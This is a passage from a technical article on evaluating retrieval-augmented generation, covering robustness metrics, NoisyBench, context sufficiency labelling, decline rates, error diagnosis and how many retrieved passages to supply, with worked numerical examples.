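- **Retrieval size robustness** is the share of combinations for which f(q, k, o) ≥ f(q, j, o) at every smaller number of passages j. The smallest k has nothing to compare with, so it does not count.
- **Retrieval order robustness** is the average of 1 − 2σ over all combinations of q and k, where σ is the standard deviation of f across the orders. Since σ cannot exceed 0.5 for scores between 0 and 1, the measure also runs from 0 to 1.

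This invented example has four questions, two values of k and two orders:

| Question | No passages | k = 5, original order | k = 5, reversed | k = 10, original order | k = 10, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Of the 16 answers given with passages, only the answer to question C with ten passages in the original order is worse than the closed-book answer. The no-degradation rate is therefore 15/16, or 93.8%.

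Size robustness compares each of the eight answers at k = 10 with the answer to the same question at k = 5, with the documents in the same order. Only the answer to question C in the original order gets worse, so the result is 7/8, or 87.5%.

Order robustness is the average score over eight pairs of answers. The two answers in each pair come from the same documents in different orders. They disagree for question B at k = 5 and for question C at k = 10, so σ is 0.5 and the score is 0 for those pairs. The other six pairs score 1, so order robustness is 6/8, or 75%.

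Question D gets full marks on all three measures even though the system never answers it correctly. Cao and colleagues therefore also multiply the geometric mean of the three measures by average accuracy with retrieval. Here that gives 85% × 62.5%, or 53%.

### Why a stronger model can score lower

A model can only lose an answer that it had. In the example, questions B and D cannot lower the no-degradation rate, because the closed-book answers were already wrong. For right-or-wrong scores:

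no-degradation rate = 1 − c × h

The rate is 1 − c × h, where c is closed-book accuracy and h is the share of correct closed-book answers that become wrong with retrieval. If a weak model answers 30% of questions correctly without retrieval, and retrieval makes 20% of those answers wrong, its rate is 1 − 0.30 × 0.20, or 94%. A stronger model that answers 70% correctly and loses only 10% of those answers has a rate of 1 − 0.70 × 0.10, or 93%. The stronger model has the lower rate even though its h is half as large. Model comparisons should therefore report c and h as well as the rate.

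### Results with ordinary search results

In the first version of their paper, from May 2025, Cao and colleagues tested 11 models on 1,500 questions with 5 to 100 passages. Every model scored above 80% for robustness, and GPT-4o and o3-mini scored above 90%.

A revised version uses newer models, including GPT-5, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 1,891 questions. Of these, 1,500 come from three sets of short-answer questions: Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO. Another 200 are customer-support questions that need long answers (WixQA), and 191 are scientific claims to verify. Each model receives passages from BM25 and from an embedding retriever, at six values of k, in original, reversed and reranked order.

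All 11 models scored above 75% on all three measures. Cao and colleagues contrast this with studies that used artificial documents and found models fragile. But such scores still leave many spoiled answers. If each model had kept the best answer it had produced at any k up to that point, GPT-5's performance would have risen by 8 points and that of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, by 15. These gains are upper limits, because choosing the best of several attempts also counts lucky answers.

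The customer-support questions gave much worse results. In a check on 50 of them, size robustness was only about 47%, whether the score came from word overlap or from language models that counted the facts covered. Much of the apparent harm from extra passages, which showed up more than half the time, could be random variation, because long answers receive graded scores and a slight change in wording can count as a decline. If extra passages had no effect and scores varied at random, the score at the second k would be the best so far half the time, at the third k a third of the time, and so on down to a sixth, for an average of 29%. Cao and colleagues ran each setting once, and commercial models can give different answers to an identical prompt. Running some prompts twice would show how much scores appear to decline when nothing has changed.

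Claude models were also more robust when the passages appeared in a search tool's output than when they appeared in the user's message.

### NoisyBench

*Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports far larger losses. Its benchmark, NoisyBench, adds noise to 2,766 questions from 11 datasets. Three test RAG, three test reasoning, three test alignment (including BBQ, a test of social bias) and two test tool use by agents. The noise consists of random documents, unrelated chat histories or hard negatives (texts that look relevant but do not help).

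The RAG datasets already included hard negatives. For the other tasks, the researchers had Gemini-2.5-Pro write them, with instructions to make the problem harder without changing the correct answer. A language model then checked that each text left the question intact and did not reveal the answer, and the researchers discarded the 2.7% that failed. Most of the noise texts were longer than 12,000 tokens.

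Hard negatives lowered Gemini-2.5-Pro's average score by 38.3%. The average of a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, fell by 80.6%.

These averages are harmonic means, calculated by dividing the number of scores by the sum of their reciprocals, so one very low score pulls them down sharply. Suppose a model scores 50, 50 and 20 on three tests, and noise reduces the 20 to 2. The arithmetic mean falls from 40 to 34, or 15%, but the harmonic mean falls from 33.3 to 5.6, or 83%. For the small DeepSeek model, the arithmetic mean of the 11 scores falls from about 48.5 to 26.8. This 45% loss is still severe, but it is a little over half the loss in the harmonic mean.

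The January 2026 version of the paper is also inconsistent about the cause of large drops on the bias test. In the text, the researchers attribute them to random distractors, but their results table lists them under hard negatives. The ICLR 2026 abstract repeats the main findings without resolving this, so it is safer to rely on the table.

Other results from NoisyBench are less sensitive to the choice of average. Among Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, performance generally dropped less in larger models, but the drops were nearly identical for the 14B and 32B models. Mixing several kinds of noise did more harm than any single kind, even when the total length stayed the same.

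### Longer reasoning and lower accuracy

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. *Lost in the Noise* found that under noise, longer reasoning was correlated with lower accuracy, and its abstract presents this as extra computation making performance worse. But question difficulty could also explain the correlation, since models tend to reason longer about harder questions and get more of them wrong.

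One of the paper's analyses is open to this objection. The researchers sorted pairs of questions and noise texts into five groups by how similar the question and the noise text were. In the more similar groups, the models used more reasoning tokens and answered less accurately. But each group contains different questions, which may also differ in difficulty.

Another analysis largely avoids the problem. The researchers generated five answers to each question, sorted them by length and compared the accuracy of the shorter and longer ones. If they sorted within each question, as the description suggests, every length group contains the same mix of questions, so differences in difficulty don't affect the comparison. Without noise, longer reasoning was associated with higher accuracy on MuSiQue and a retail task for agents, but with lower accuracy on the bias test and a logic test. With hard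 negatives, it was associated with lower accuracy on every dataset in the analysis.

Even so, longer reasoning may result from confusion rather than cause it. A model that has started to follow a misleading text may write more to reconcile that text with the question. To separate these explanations, a tester would have to control the amount of reasoning, for instance by randomly assigning different token limits to the same prompts.

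An unusually long chain of reasoning may be a useful warning sign, but it is not a reason to turn reasoning off, because the closest evidence suggests that models are less robust without it. When Cao and colleagues switched reasoning off or reduced it to the minimum, GPT and Qwen models became clearly less robust, even on questions that need only one fact. Tan and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with and without reasoning, and those without it were prone to choose highly misleading answers.

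### How both sets of results can hold

Gemini-2.5-Pro scored above 75% on each of Cao and colleagues' measures but lost 38.3% of its average score on NoisyBench, so differences between models cannot explain the gap between the two studies' results. The tests also differ in several ways.

Cao and colleagues used real search results, which often contain the answer. A gold passage can correct a wrong closed-book answer, and it also protects against near-misses, as *MisleadQA* showed. The noise in NoisyBench is either unrelated to the question or only looks relevant, so it can easily lower a score but is unlikely to raise one. Eight of NoisyBench's 11 datasets do not test RAG. In one example from the bias test, a lawyer and a bartender discuss how they came to their jobs, and the model is asked which of them did well at school. The correct answer is that nobody can tell, but with random documents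 in the prompt, a model relied on a stereotype and chose the lawyer. This is a real failure, but it is weak evidence of how well a model finds a fact among search results.

The choice of measure widens the gap. The small DeepSeek model's arithmetic mean fell by 21.7 points. If each score is the share of correct answers and every dataset counts equally, at least 21.7% of its answers went from right to wrong. Its no-degradation rate, measured against its answers without noise, could then be as high as about 78%, even though the same result can also be reported as an 80.6% drop.

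Other recent benchmarks suggest that the choice of passages and task matters. In *SealQA*, Pham and colleagues (2026) found that current models still fail to reliably identify the relevant documents when there are many distractors. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Large Language Models for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Caldas Velasquez and de Souza (2025) compared 13 models on a test based on journalism, with varying amounts of noise added. Large open models with about 70 billion parameters tolerated noise as well as the best closed ones.

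The most useful figure for judging a system before release is the share of its correct closed-book answers that become wrong when it uses its own retriever, measured on questions from its own users. Tests with hard distractors, chosen from the same document collection for their distracting effect, can then show how much worse the results could become if searches get harder. NoisyBench's 38.3% cannot replace either measurement because it depends on texts that an ordinary retriever would seldom return.

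## Tracing a wrong answer to the retriever or to the model

When a RAG system answers wrongly, either the prompt lacked the necessary information or the model failed to use it. The first case calls for work on the search, the second for work on the model or the prompt. The accuracy formula given earlier separates the two cases by grouping questions according to whether their context is sufficient. Applying it requires an exact definition of sufficiency and a reliable way to label it.

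### What counts as sufficient

Joren and colleagues call a context sufficient for a question if and only if some answer to the question is plausible given the information in the context. "Plausible" means that it could answer the question at all, so the answer to a question about a birthplace must be a place.

A passage can be relevant to a question without being sufficient to answer it. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) illustrates this with a question about which famous laboratory had the room 404 that supposedly gave the "Page Not Found" error code its name. A passage explaining that typing errors and moved pages cause 404 errors is highly relevant but insufficient, because it doesn't name a laboratory. A passage that places room 404 at CERN is sufficient.

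Sufficiency also differs from entailment, which tests whether the text supports a known answer. Sufficiency requires only that the text support some plausible answer. If two people share a name, and the answer key concerns one while the passages describe the other, the passages fail the entailment test but are still sufficient. Because sufficiency doesn't require an answer key, a builder can apply it to live user questions.

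Sufficient text doesn't have to be true either. The passage about CERN is sufficient even though the room 404 story is generally thought to be a legend. An outdated price list is also sufficient for a question about today's price if nothing in it shows its age. If the model repeats the old price, it has read the list correctly, and the error comes from the document collection.

Joren and colleagues work through several hard cases:

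| Question | Retrieved text | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|
| Where was Bob born? | Bob's mother was born in New York. | No |
| Where was Bob born? | Bob's mother is Alice, and all of Alice's children were born in New York. | Yes |
| What sport does Mia play? | Mia from New York plays basketball. Mia from California plays volleyball. | Yes |
| What country does Ali live in? | Ali lives in Paris. | No |
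| What country does Ali live in? | Ali lives in Paris, and took the train from Paris to Marseille this weekend. | Yes |

The Bob examples show that a reader may combine facts from the text but may not invent a link between them. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient because it could mean Paris, Texas. The train journey resolves the ambiguity, but only for a reader who knows that no train runs from Texas to France. The label therefore depends partly on how much general knowledge the labeller allows.

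The Mia example is less convincing. Nothing shows which Mia the user means, but Joren and colleagues count the text as sufficient because it contains the answer for either one. Elsewhere, they count the text as insufficient for a question about the spouse of "a cast member" of a film, where the text lists many cast members and nothing shows which one is meant. A team should decide how to treat such questions before labelling.

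### Labelling sufficiency automatically

Reading every prompt by hand is slow, so Joren and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro judge whether each one contained enough information to answer the question. Their instructions tell the model to list the smaller questions it must settle, including hidden assumptions and any arithmetic, answer them, and then output 1 for sufficient or 0 for insufficient. With one worked example in the instructions, Gemini agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 cases. Without the example it agreed on 87%, and a simple search for the correct answer in the text agreed on 80.9%.

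With 115 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the rater's accuracy runs from about 87% to 96%. Joren and colleagues chose difficult cases, so the rater may do better on ordinary ones. But the cases came from PopQA, FreshQA, Natural Questions and EntityQuestions, so they don't test the rater on MuSiQue or HotpotQA, two of the three question sets it later labeled.

Other raters have done worse. The rater in *SkillPager* (2026) agreed with people on 82.3% of 96 cases, and its own repeated votes had split on half of the 96. In *S2G-RAG* (2026), the rater accepted only 6.4% of insufficient contexts but rejected 31.6% of sufficient ones. A builder who relied on such a rater would blame the retriever for many of the model's errors.

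In *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) built a harder test from closely matched pairs of contexts, only one of which is sufficient to answer the question. For "When was Parasite's director born?", the sufficient context names the director and gives his birth year. The insufficient one replaces the birth year with a sentence about an award. Across six datasets, a frontier model that judged sufficiency scored the sufficient context higher in 78.4% of pairs, where chance is 50%.

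Some teams skip the rater and call a context insufficient whenever it contains no gold passage. *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (Kochergin and Konovalov, 2026) tested this shortcut with four retrievers on a set of conversations and found that it wrongly attributed failures to the retriever more often when the retriever was better. With the weakest retriever, 28% of the contexts without a gold passage still held the answer, and with the strongest, 72% did. The answer was often in a near-copy of the gold passage, a neighbouring piece of the same page, or a passage that the benchmark wrongly listed as irrelevant.

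Kochergin and Konovalov recommend using raters from more than one model family to label what each context contains. As a control, they suggest giving a rater passages retrieved for a different conversation and counting how often it labels them sufficient. Qwen3-14B never did, but SmolLM3-3B did 30.7% of the time.

### How models of 2024 used their context

Joren and colleagues applied their rater to three question sets. FreshQA asks about facts that change, and its makers chose the source pages by hand, so 77.4% of its questions had sufficient context, compared with under half on MuSiQue. This is how often each model answered correctly:

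| Model | FreshQA: sufficient / insufficient | MuSiQue: sufficient / insufficient | HotpotQA: sufficient / insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89.1% / 41.2% | 83.4% / 49.5% | 67.5% / 49.4% |
| GPT-4o | 89.1% / 44.1% | 83.4% / 61.4% | 71.9% / 59.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73.1% / 33.3% | 74.0% / 40.4% | 66.7% / 38.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 27.5% / 6.9% | 23.3% / 10.1% | 64.1% / 37.9% |

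Even with sufficient context, the three leading models failed on 11% to 33% of questions, and better retrieval alone could not have fixed those errors. Gemma failed on about three-quarters of the FreshQA and MuSiQue questions that had sufficient context, so the model is the obvious place to start looking for the cause.

Some of these failures may not be reading errors. Joren and colleagues found cases where the source contradicted the answer key, so a model that read the source correctly was marked wrong. In other cases the model had all the facts but failed to combine them or do the arithmetic. They could not determine the cause in a substantial number of cases.

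### Right answers without enough evidence

Joren and colleagues attribute most of the 35–62% of right answers without sufficient context to knowledge from training. But models also answered correctly on questions that they had failed without passages, and a manual review suggested several reasons:

- **Luck.** A yes-or-no question gives a 50% chance, and a question about which of two bands has more members also leaves few options.
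- **A missing link.** One question asks who first voiced the character whose series includes *Mickey's Safari in Letterland*. The text describes the game and, separately, says that Walt Disney voiced Mickey Mouse. The model has to infer that the game belongs to the Mickey Mouse series.
- **Complex reasoning.** One question requires cross-referencing lists of cycling races and their winners, year by year.
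- **A good guess at the meaning.** The question is ambiguous, and the model happens to choose the reading in the answer key.
- **Labelling errors.** The rater misjudged the context, or the grader misjudged the answer.

Labelling errors may matter more than their place in this list suggests. Of the 115 cases with human labels, 52 had insufficient context. Gemini and Claude answered only 9.6% of those correctly, and GPT-4o answered 23.1%. The sample is small and its questions differ from those in the larger sets, but these rates are far enough below 35–62% to warrant caution about that range.

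A correct answer without sufficient context is not evidence that the retriever worked. It may also be unacceptable in a system that must show a source for every statement.

### Do passages make a model decline less?

Joren and colleagues also compared how often models declined with and without passages:

| Model | Declined without passages | Declined with passages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |
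| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |

These figures can't establish their suggestion that any context makes a model more confident, even when the context does not answer the question. Gemini's 100% comes from FreshQA, where a model without search has good reason to decline because the facts keep changing. Most FreshQA questions became answerable once the model had the passages, so much of the fall was appropriate. The prompt also told models to answer from the search results and did not mention declining.

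Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions when it had no context and 66.1% when it had insufficient context. But the first figure covers all the questions, and the second covers only those whose context was insufficient, which may be harder.

*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, October 2026), a much larger test, found the opposite. Its questions about the game *Minecraft* include 300 on features added after the date of the newest page in the search collection. The 27 models, some tested with reasoning both on and off, responded that they lacked the information on an average of 17.1% of these 300 questions without retrieval and 56.4% with five passages. The increase was statistically significant in 38 of 40 configurations.

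Thakur and colleagues count a reply as declining only if it states that the model doesn't know the answer. Asked about copper horse armour, which was missing from the collection, one model replied that no such item existed and that it would therefore give zero protection. The model had no basis for that claim, so they scored the reply as a failure. Neither larger nor newer models were significantly better at stating that they didn't know.

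Part of the disagreement comes from how often the models decline without passages. A model that already declines every question can only decline less when it gets passages, while one that seldom admits ignorance has room to decline more. Instructions also affect how often a model declines. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) tested a model with an instruction to answer only from the context. The model declined in all 147 runs with off-topic passages, although it had answered 83.7% correctly without passages under a different instruction.

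The content of the passages also has a large effect. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, gave four open models passages with different amounts of evidence. This is how often the models declined:

| Model | On topic, no evidence | Partial evidence | Complete evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 57.8% | 42.6% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 41.8% | 27.9% | 1.3% |
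| gpt-oss-120b | 31.9% | 21.2% | 2.4% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The levels are not typical of ordinary use, because the researchers kept only questions that the model had first answered wrongly, and most prompts repeated that wrong answer. It is still informative that every model declined to answer less often with partial evidence than with none, even though partial evidence may not be enough to answer the question.

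In *CLADE*, Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026) isolated one cause. They asked three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters which disease a drug treats. Lovastatin, for example, treats familial hyperlipidemia, but a page might name only the broader family, hyperlipidemia. Models declined to answer 28.5 points more often when given pages that named neither the disease nor its family than when given no page, and 14.7 points more often when the pages named only the family. The researchers then edited pages that named the disease. Models declined 17.4 points less often when the researchers replaced the disease's name with the family's than when they deleted the sentence naming it.

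Search results that are related to the question but don't answer it have a similar effect. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), the refusal rate on unanswerable legal questions fell from 95.0% with random passages to 74.0% with passages retrieved by BM25.

Telling small and medium-sized models to decline when evidence is insufficient does not reliably stop them from answering. Chen and colleagues told 12 models of up to 32 billion parameters to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered 40.0% to 99.3% of the questions with insufficient evidence, and some declined more than a quarter of those with sufficient evidence. An overall decline rate hides both errors, so builders should report the rate separately for sufficient and insufficient contexts.

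### Diagnosing 200 questions

Suppose a team collects 200 questions from its users, labels the context of each as sufficient or not, and grades the answers. The results in this invented example are:

| Context | Right | Wrong | Declined | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | 108 | 16 | 6 | 130 |
| Insufficient | 20 | 35 | 15 | 70 |
| Total | 128 | 51 | 21 | 200 |

The model answers 108 of 130 questions correctly when the context is sufficient, or 83.1%. If perfect retrieval gave all 200 questions sufficient context, and the added questions were no harder, the system would answer about 166 correctly (200 × 0.831). If the retriever stayed the same but the model answered correctly whenever the context was sufficient, the system would answer 150 correctly (130 plus the 20 it already gets right without sufficient context). The system now answers 128 correctly, so perfect retrieval would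 add about 38 correct answers, compared with 22 from the better model.

The 70 added questions may well be harder, since the retriever failed on them. Perfect retrieval would still give the better result if the model answered more than 60% of them correctly, because 108 + 0.60 × 70 = 150. Perfect retrieval may also be impossible, because the collection may not contain every answer. Searching the collection by hand for the answers to a sample of the 70 would help check this.

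In the 35 wrong answers without sufficient context, the search failed and the model answered anyway. Some diagnostic tools hide one of these two faults. *RAGExplorer* (2026), for example, runs its checks in a fixed order and assigns each wrong answer one primary cause. Declining all 70 questions would remove the 35 wrong answers but also lose 20 right ones, so Joren and colleagues combine the sufficiency label with the model's confidence when deciding whether to answer.

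Labelling errors are most likely among the 16 wrong answers with sufficient context and the 20 right answers without it. A person can read those 36 cases in an afternoon and should check the answer key at the same time.

The team can then rerun the 22 failures that had sufficient context, giving the model only the gold passages. If an answer becomes correct, the other passages or their arrangement probably caused the failure.

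In the example, 31% of the wrong answers came with sufficient context, and real systems can have a similar mix of faults. *FAIR-RAG* (2025) analysed 200 errors and found that the generator had received the correct evidence in 31.0% of them. The mix depends on the questions, however. On TriviaQA, which asks about obscure facts, retrieval failures made up 47% of the errors.

### Where the evidence was lost

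"Insufficient context" does not show where the evidence disappeared, and the retriever is only one possibility. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* follows the evidence for 500 questions through four stages:

- **Preprocessing failure:** splitting or filtering the documents removes the answer before any search.
- **Retrieval failure:** no retrieved passage comes from the paragraph that the question is about.
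- **Packing failure:** the answer is missing from the final prompt, for instance because the retrieved passages exceed the length limit.
- **Generation failure:** the answer is in the prompt, but the model's output does not match it.

Preprocessing alone lost the answers to 23 of the 500 questions when passages were 80 tokens long, because the system discarded very short leftover pieces. With 140-token passages, it lost the answers to three.

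The model's output matched the correct answer most often with three passages of up to 120 tokens. In that setting, the system retrieved the right paragraph for 79.0% of questions, the prompt contained the answer for 76.6%, and the output matched it exactly for 49.6%. The largest loss therefore came after the answer had reached the prompt. With five passages, the prompt contained the answer more often (81.8%), but exact matches fell to 19.6%.

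That result may come from truncated prompts rather than from a model overwhelmed by text. The generator was FLAN-T5-base, a small older model, and the system cut its input at 512 tokens. The prompt placed the question after the passages, so cutting a long prompt at the end would have removed the question. The study mentions truncation as a possible cause but did not test it separately. Its scheme would record such a case as a generation failure even though the model never received the question. A builder should therefore read some prompts in full, exactly as the model received them, before replacing the model.

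Checking whether the answer's exact words appear in the prompt can also mislead. In one run with added noise, the answer appeared in 60.8% of prompts, but the system had retrieved the right paragraph for only 59.2% of questions, so some matches must have come from other paragraphs. Labelling whether the evidence is sufficient, both in everything the retriever returned and in the final prompt, avoids this problem and shows how much evidence is lost when the prompt is packed.

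Systems that search several times are harder to diagnose, because an early error may surface only in a later step. In *When Failures Propagate*, Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026) planted faults at known steps of such searches. When the fault was at the second or third step, a language model reviewing the record afterwards identified that step in fewer than half of the failures.

Changing one stage and rerunning the system gives more direct evidence. When Pagadala and colleagues put the right page at the top of the first search results, their search agents often did not open it. Placing the decisive passage in the prompt, rather than a neutral one, raised accuracy by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 for Nemotron. Even then, Nemotron used up its search budget and gave no answer in 19 of 51 runs, which better ranking would not fix.

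## Choosing how many passages to supply

Retrieval depth (k) is usually the easiest setting to change once a team knows how many of its errors come from missing evidence and how many from misreading. Raising k tends to reduce errors from missing evidence but increase errors from misreading.

### Why a middle depth can win

Recall never falls as the number of passages, k, grows, because the top 20 passages include the top 5, but precision usually falls. The gains in recall soon shrink. In *LongRAG*, Jiang, Ma and Chen (2024) searched Wikipedia passages of about 130 tokens for answers to questions from Natural Questions. The first passage contained the answer for 52.2% of questions, the top 100 for 89.9% and the top 200 for 91.3%. The second hundred passages raised recall by 1.4 points and added about 14,000 tokens to each prompt.

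The accuracy formula given earlier shows what this does to the answers. In this invented example, recall stands in for S, the share of questions with sufficient context:

| k | Recall | Accuracy when the answer is present | Accuracy when it is absent | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.69 |
| 20 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.15 | 0.85 × 0.82 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.72 |
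| 50 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.12 | 0.90 × 0.72 + 0.10 × 0.12 = 0.66 |

Going from 5 to 20 passages raises recall by 15 points. Accuracy when the answer is among them falls from 90% to 82%, but it would have to fall to 78.5% to cancel the gain in recall. Going from 20 to 50 passages adds 5 points of recall, which would make up for a fall in accuracy from 82% to 78.6%. Accuracy actually falls to 72%, so supplying 50 passages gives worse results than supplying 20.

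With a stronger retriever, accuracy peaks at fewer passages because further passages add less recall. *A Unified Model and Document Representation for On-Device Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) found that accuracy was highest with one or two documents from its own retriever and about three from ColBERT, a weaker one. With BM25, the weakest, accuracy was still rising at five documents. The paper proposes this explanation but leaves a fuller test to later work.

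### The curve in models of 2024

Jin and colleagues measured how the accuracy of Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-Nemo-12B and Gemini-1.5-Pro on Natural Questions changed with the number of retrieved passages, k. With the e5 retriever, whose recall at 40 passages was 90%, every model's accuracy rose at first and then either fell sharply or levelled off. With BM25, whose recall at 40 was 73%, accuracy generally kept rising or fell slightly. They found the same pattern on PopQA, where recall at 40 was 85% for e5 and 57% for BM25.

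BM25's curve is probably flatter because its recall has more room to improve and its distractors are easier to recognise than those of a stronger retriever. A flat curve is not a reason to choose BM25, since the curve can be flat at a lower accuracy.

### Do newer models still lose accuracy?

Some models do worse when given more passages, but the best models of late 2026 seem to lose little. *VELD-QA* (2026) tested nine models on questions about long documents, giving them either a retriever's three top-ranked pages or every page. With every page, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 gained 2.8 to 4.3 points, and GPT-5.5 showed no clear change. The other five lost between 3.4 points (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 13.3 points (MUSE Glimmer 30B).

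The three that gained beat the three-page prompt by 5 to 8 points on documents of up to 100 pages, but by only 1.6 to 3.5 points on longer ones. Even the best results with every page were 2.3 to 4.8 points below those with only the gold pages, so a perfect selection would still have helped.

Andreev (2026), in *Memory Depth and Reconstructed Context Width*, tested a system that gives an AI agent a memory of long group conversations. Grok 4.3 answered 89 questions at each of several retrieval sizes, from about 1,000 tokens to everything in the system's memory. In a second condition, Andreev ensured that the prompt held all the evidence, then added more of the surrounding conversation.

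| Tokens supplied | Accuracy with retrieved text | Accuracy with the evidence guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 42.7% | not tested |
| 4,000 | 60.7% | 66.3% |
| 8,000 | 64.0% | 68.5% |
| 16,000 | 69.7% | 67.4% |
| 32,000 | 67.4% | 73.0% |
| Everything | 69.7% | 74.2% |

Accuracy with retrieved text levelled off at 8,000 to 16,000 tokens. When the evidence was guaranteed to be included, supplying full archives of 68,000 to 71,000 tokens did no visible harm compared with supplying the evidence alone, which gave 69.7% accuracy. But 89 questions are too few to rule out a loss of several percentage points. On the 38 questions that Andreev used to develop the system, accuracy with guaranteed evidence fell from 71.1% at 16,000 tokens to 63.2% with the full archive, a difference of three questions.

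*AuthTrace* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses essays by five modern Chinese writers. Each writer returns to the same themes, so a search finds many passages that resemble the evidence but don't support the answer. When the researchers raised the number of passages from 5 to 15, the share that supported the answer fell from 20.8% to 9.9%, but the share of the required evidence that the search found rose from 67.2% to 76.7%. GLM-5.1's correctness score rose from 54.8 to 61.4 out of 100. Each passage had only 300 Chinese characters, so even fifteen made a short prompt, and the experiment can't show how many passages it would take for the score to start falling.

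*A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* seems to contradict this. Its system retrieved the right paragraph for 72.6% of questions at k = 2 and 83.4% at k = 5. Exact matches with the correct answer rose from 45.5% at k = 2 to 48.1% at k = 3, then fell to 36.7% at k = 5. But the system's small generator cut off long prompts, and the pattern is too erratic for distraction to explain. With 140-token passages, exact matches rose from 26.0% at k = 4 to 45.4% at k = 5, although retrieval improved by only three points.

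Other results also depend on the model:

- In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026), extra surrounding text gave GPT-5 little or no benefit once the retrieved passages held the evidence.
- GPT-4.1's accuracy in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) was roughly stable up to 32,000 tokens and then declined. It varied less when BM25 first reduced the text to 16 passages.
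- Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, scored almost the same with 2 and 20 retrieved items on the personal-memory questions in *According to Me* (2026).

Developers using a leading model can therefore use a larger k than the 2024 results suggest. With a small or older model, there is still a risk that performance will fall as k grows.

### Length without distraction

A larger k adds length as well as distractors, and length may do harm by itself. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tested this by padding short problems. They put the evidence first and the question last, with up to 30,000 tokens of filler in between. They used three kinds of filler:

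- essays by the programmer and investor Paul Graham
- blank space, which contains almost nothing to distract a model
- masked tokens, which the model cannot attend to at all.

With masked tokens, the model uses the same evidence and question as in the short prompt, and only the distance between them changes.

Du and colleagues also asked models to copy the evidence exactly, to check whether they could still find it. They used essays to pad questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, to 30,000 tokens. Llama-3.1-8B copied everything correctly in 970 of 1,000 cases, but its accuracy on the questions still fell by 24.2%.

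The next table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy with 30,000 tokens of filler. The researchers could mask tokens only in the open models, so they gave the closed models blank space instead.

| Task | Llama-3.1-8B, masked | Mistral-7B, masked | GPT-4o, blank space | Gemini 2.0, blank space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three listed numbers | −50.0 | −34.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | −19.6 | −15.1 | −7.0 | +6.2 |
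| General knowledge (MMLU) | −21.1 | −11.8 | −1.0 | −3.9 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | −50.0 | −7.9 | −3.1 | −1.8 |

The two small open models clearly lost accuracy from length alone. They lost up to 20% even when the evidence was right beside the question, with the blank space before both.

The closed models' results are uneven. Gemini improved on GSM8K at all three lengths tested, by 6.2 to 8.6 points. On HumanEval it lost 11.0 points with 7,500 tokens of blank space but only 1.8 with 30,000. If length itself caused the loss, the loss should grow with length, so chance or an odd reaction to thousands of spaces may explain part of these changes. Du and colleagues also tested a Claude model, but their table lists identical figures for two tasks. This is probably a copying error, so those figures are best ignored.

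Thirty thousand tokens is more than 200 passages of the size Jiang and colleagues used. At a more typical 3,750 masked tokens, or about 27 passages, the two open models' scores fell by between 1.7 and 11.3 points. Most of these tasks require calculation or reasoning, so scores may fall less on questions that only need a fact copied from a passage.

The number of documents affects performance separately from their total length. In *More Documents, Same Length*, Levy, Mazor and colleagues (2025) varied the number of documents while keeping the total length and the position of the relevant information constant. Models did worse on questions that require combining several facts when the same amount of text came from more documents.

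Arjmandi (2026), in *Distractor-Aware Truncation*, worked in the other direction and shortened long prompts. One of the tests, BABILong, hides simple facts in the text of books. Arjmandi kept every fact and cut the filler until a quarter of the prompt remained:

| Model | Full prompt | Filler cut, facts kept |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.6% | 27.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.5% | 42.9% |
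| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.5% | 73.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.3% | 95.0% |

Only the gains for Haiku and Sonnet were statistically significant. Arjmandi suggests that the two stronger models had no room to improve. That fits GPT-5.5, but Opus still failed on more than a quarter of the questions, so the filler can't have been the main cause of its errors.

Arjmandi also cut text from the middle of the prompts without regard to content. GPT-5.5's score then fell from 92.1% to 30.8%, because fewer than 1% of the prompts kept all their facts. Anyone testing shorter prompts therefore needs to check that the evidence is still there, or they will mistake missing evidence for an effect of length.

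### Passage size

The same number of passages, k, can supply very different amounts of text depending on passage size. Passages of 100 words became standard after a 2019 study found that size best, according to *Learning to Filter Context for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2023). The 2023 paper describes a trade-off in which longer passages are easier to retrieve but harder to answer from.

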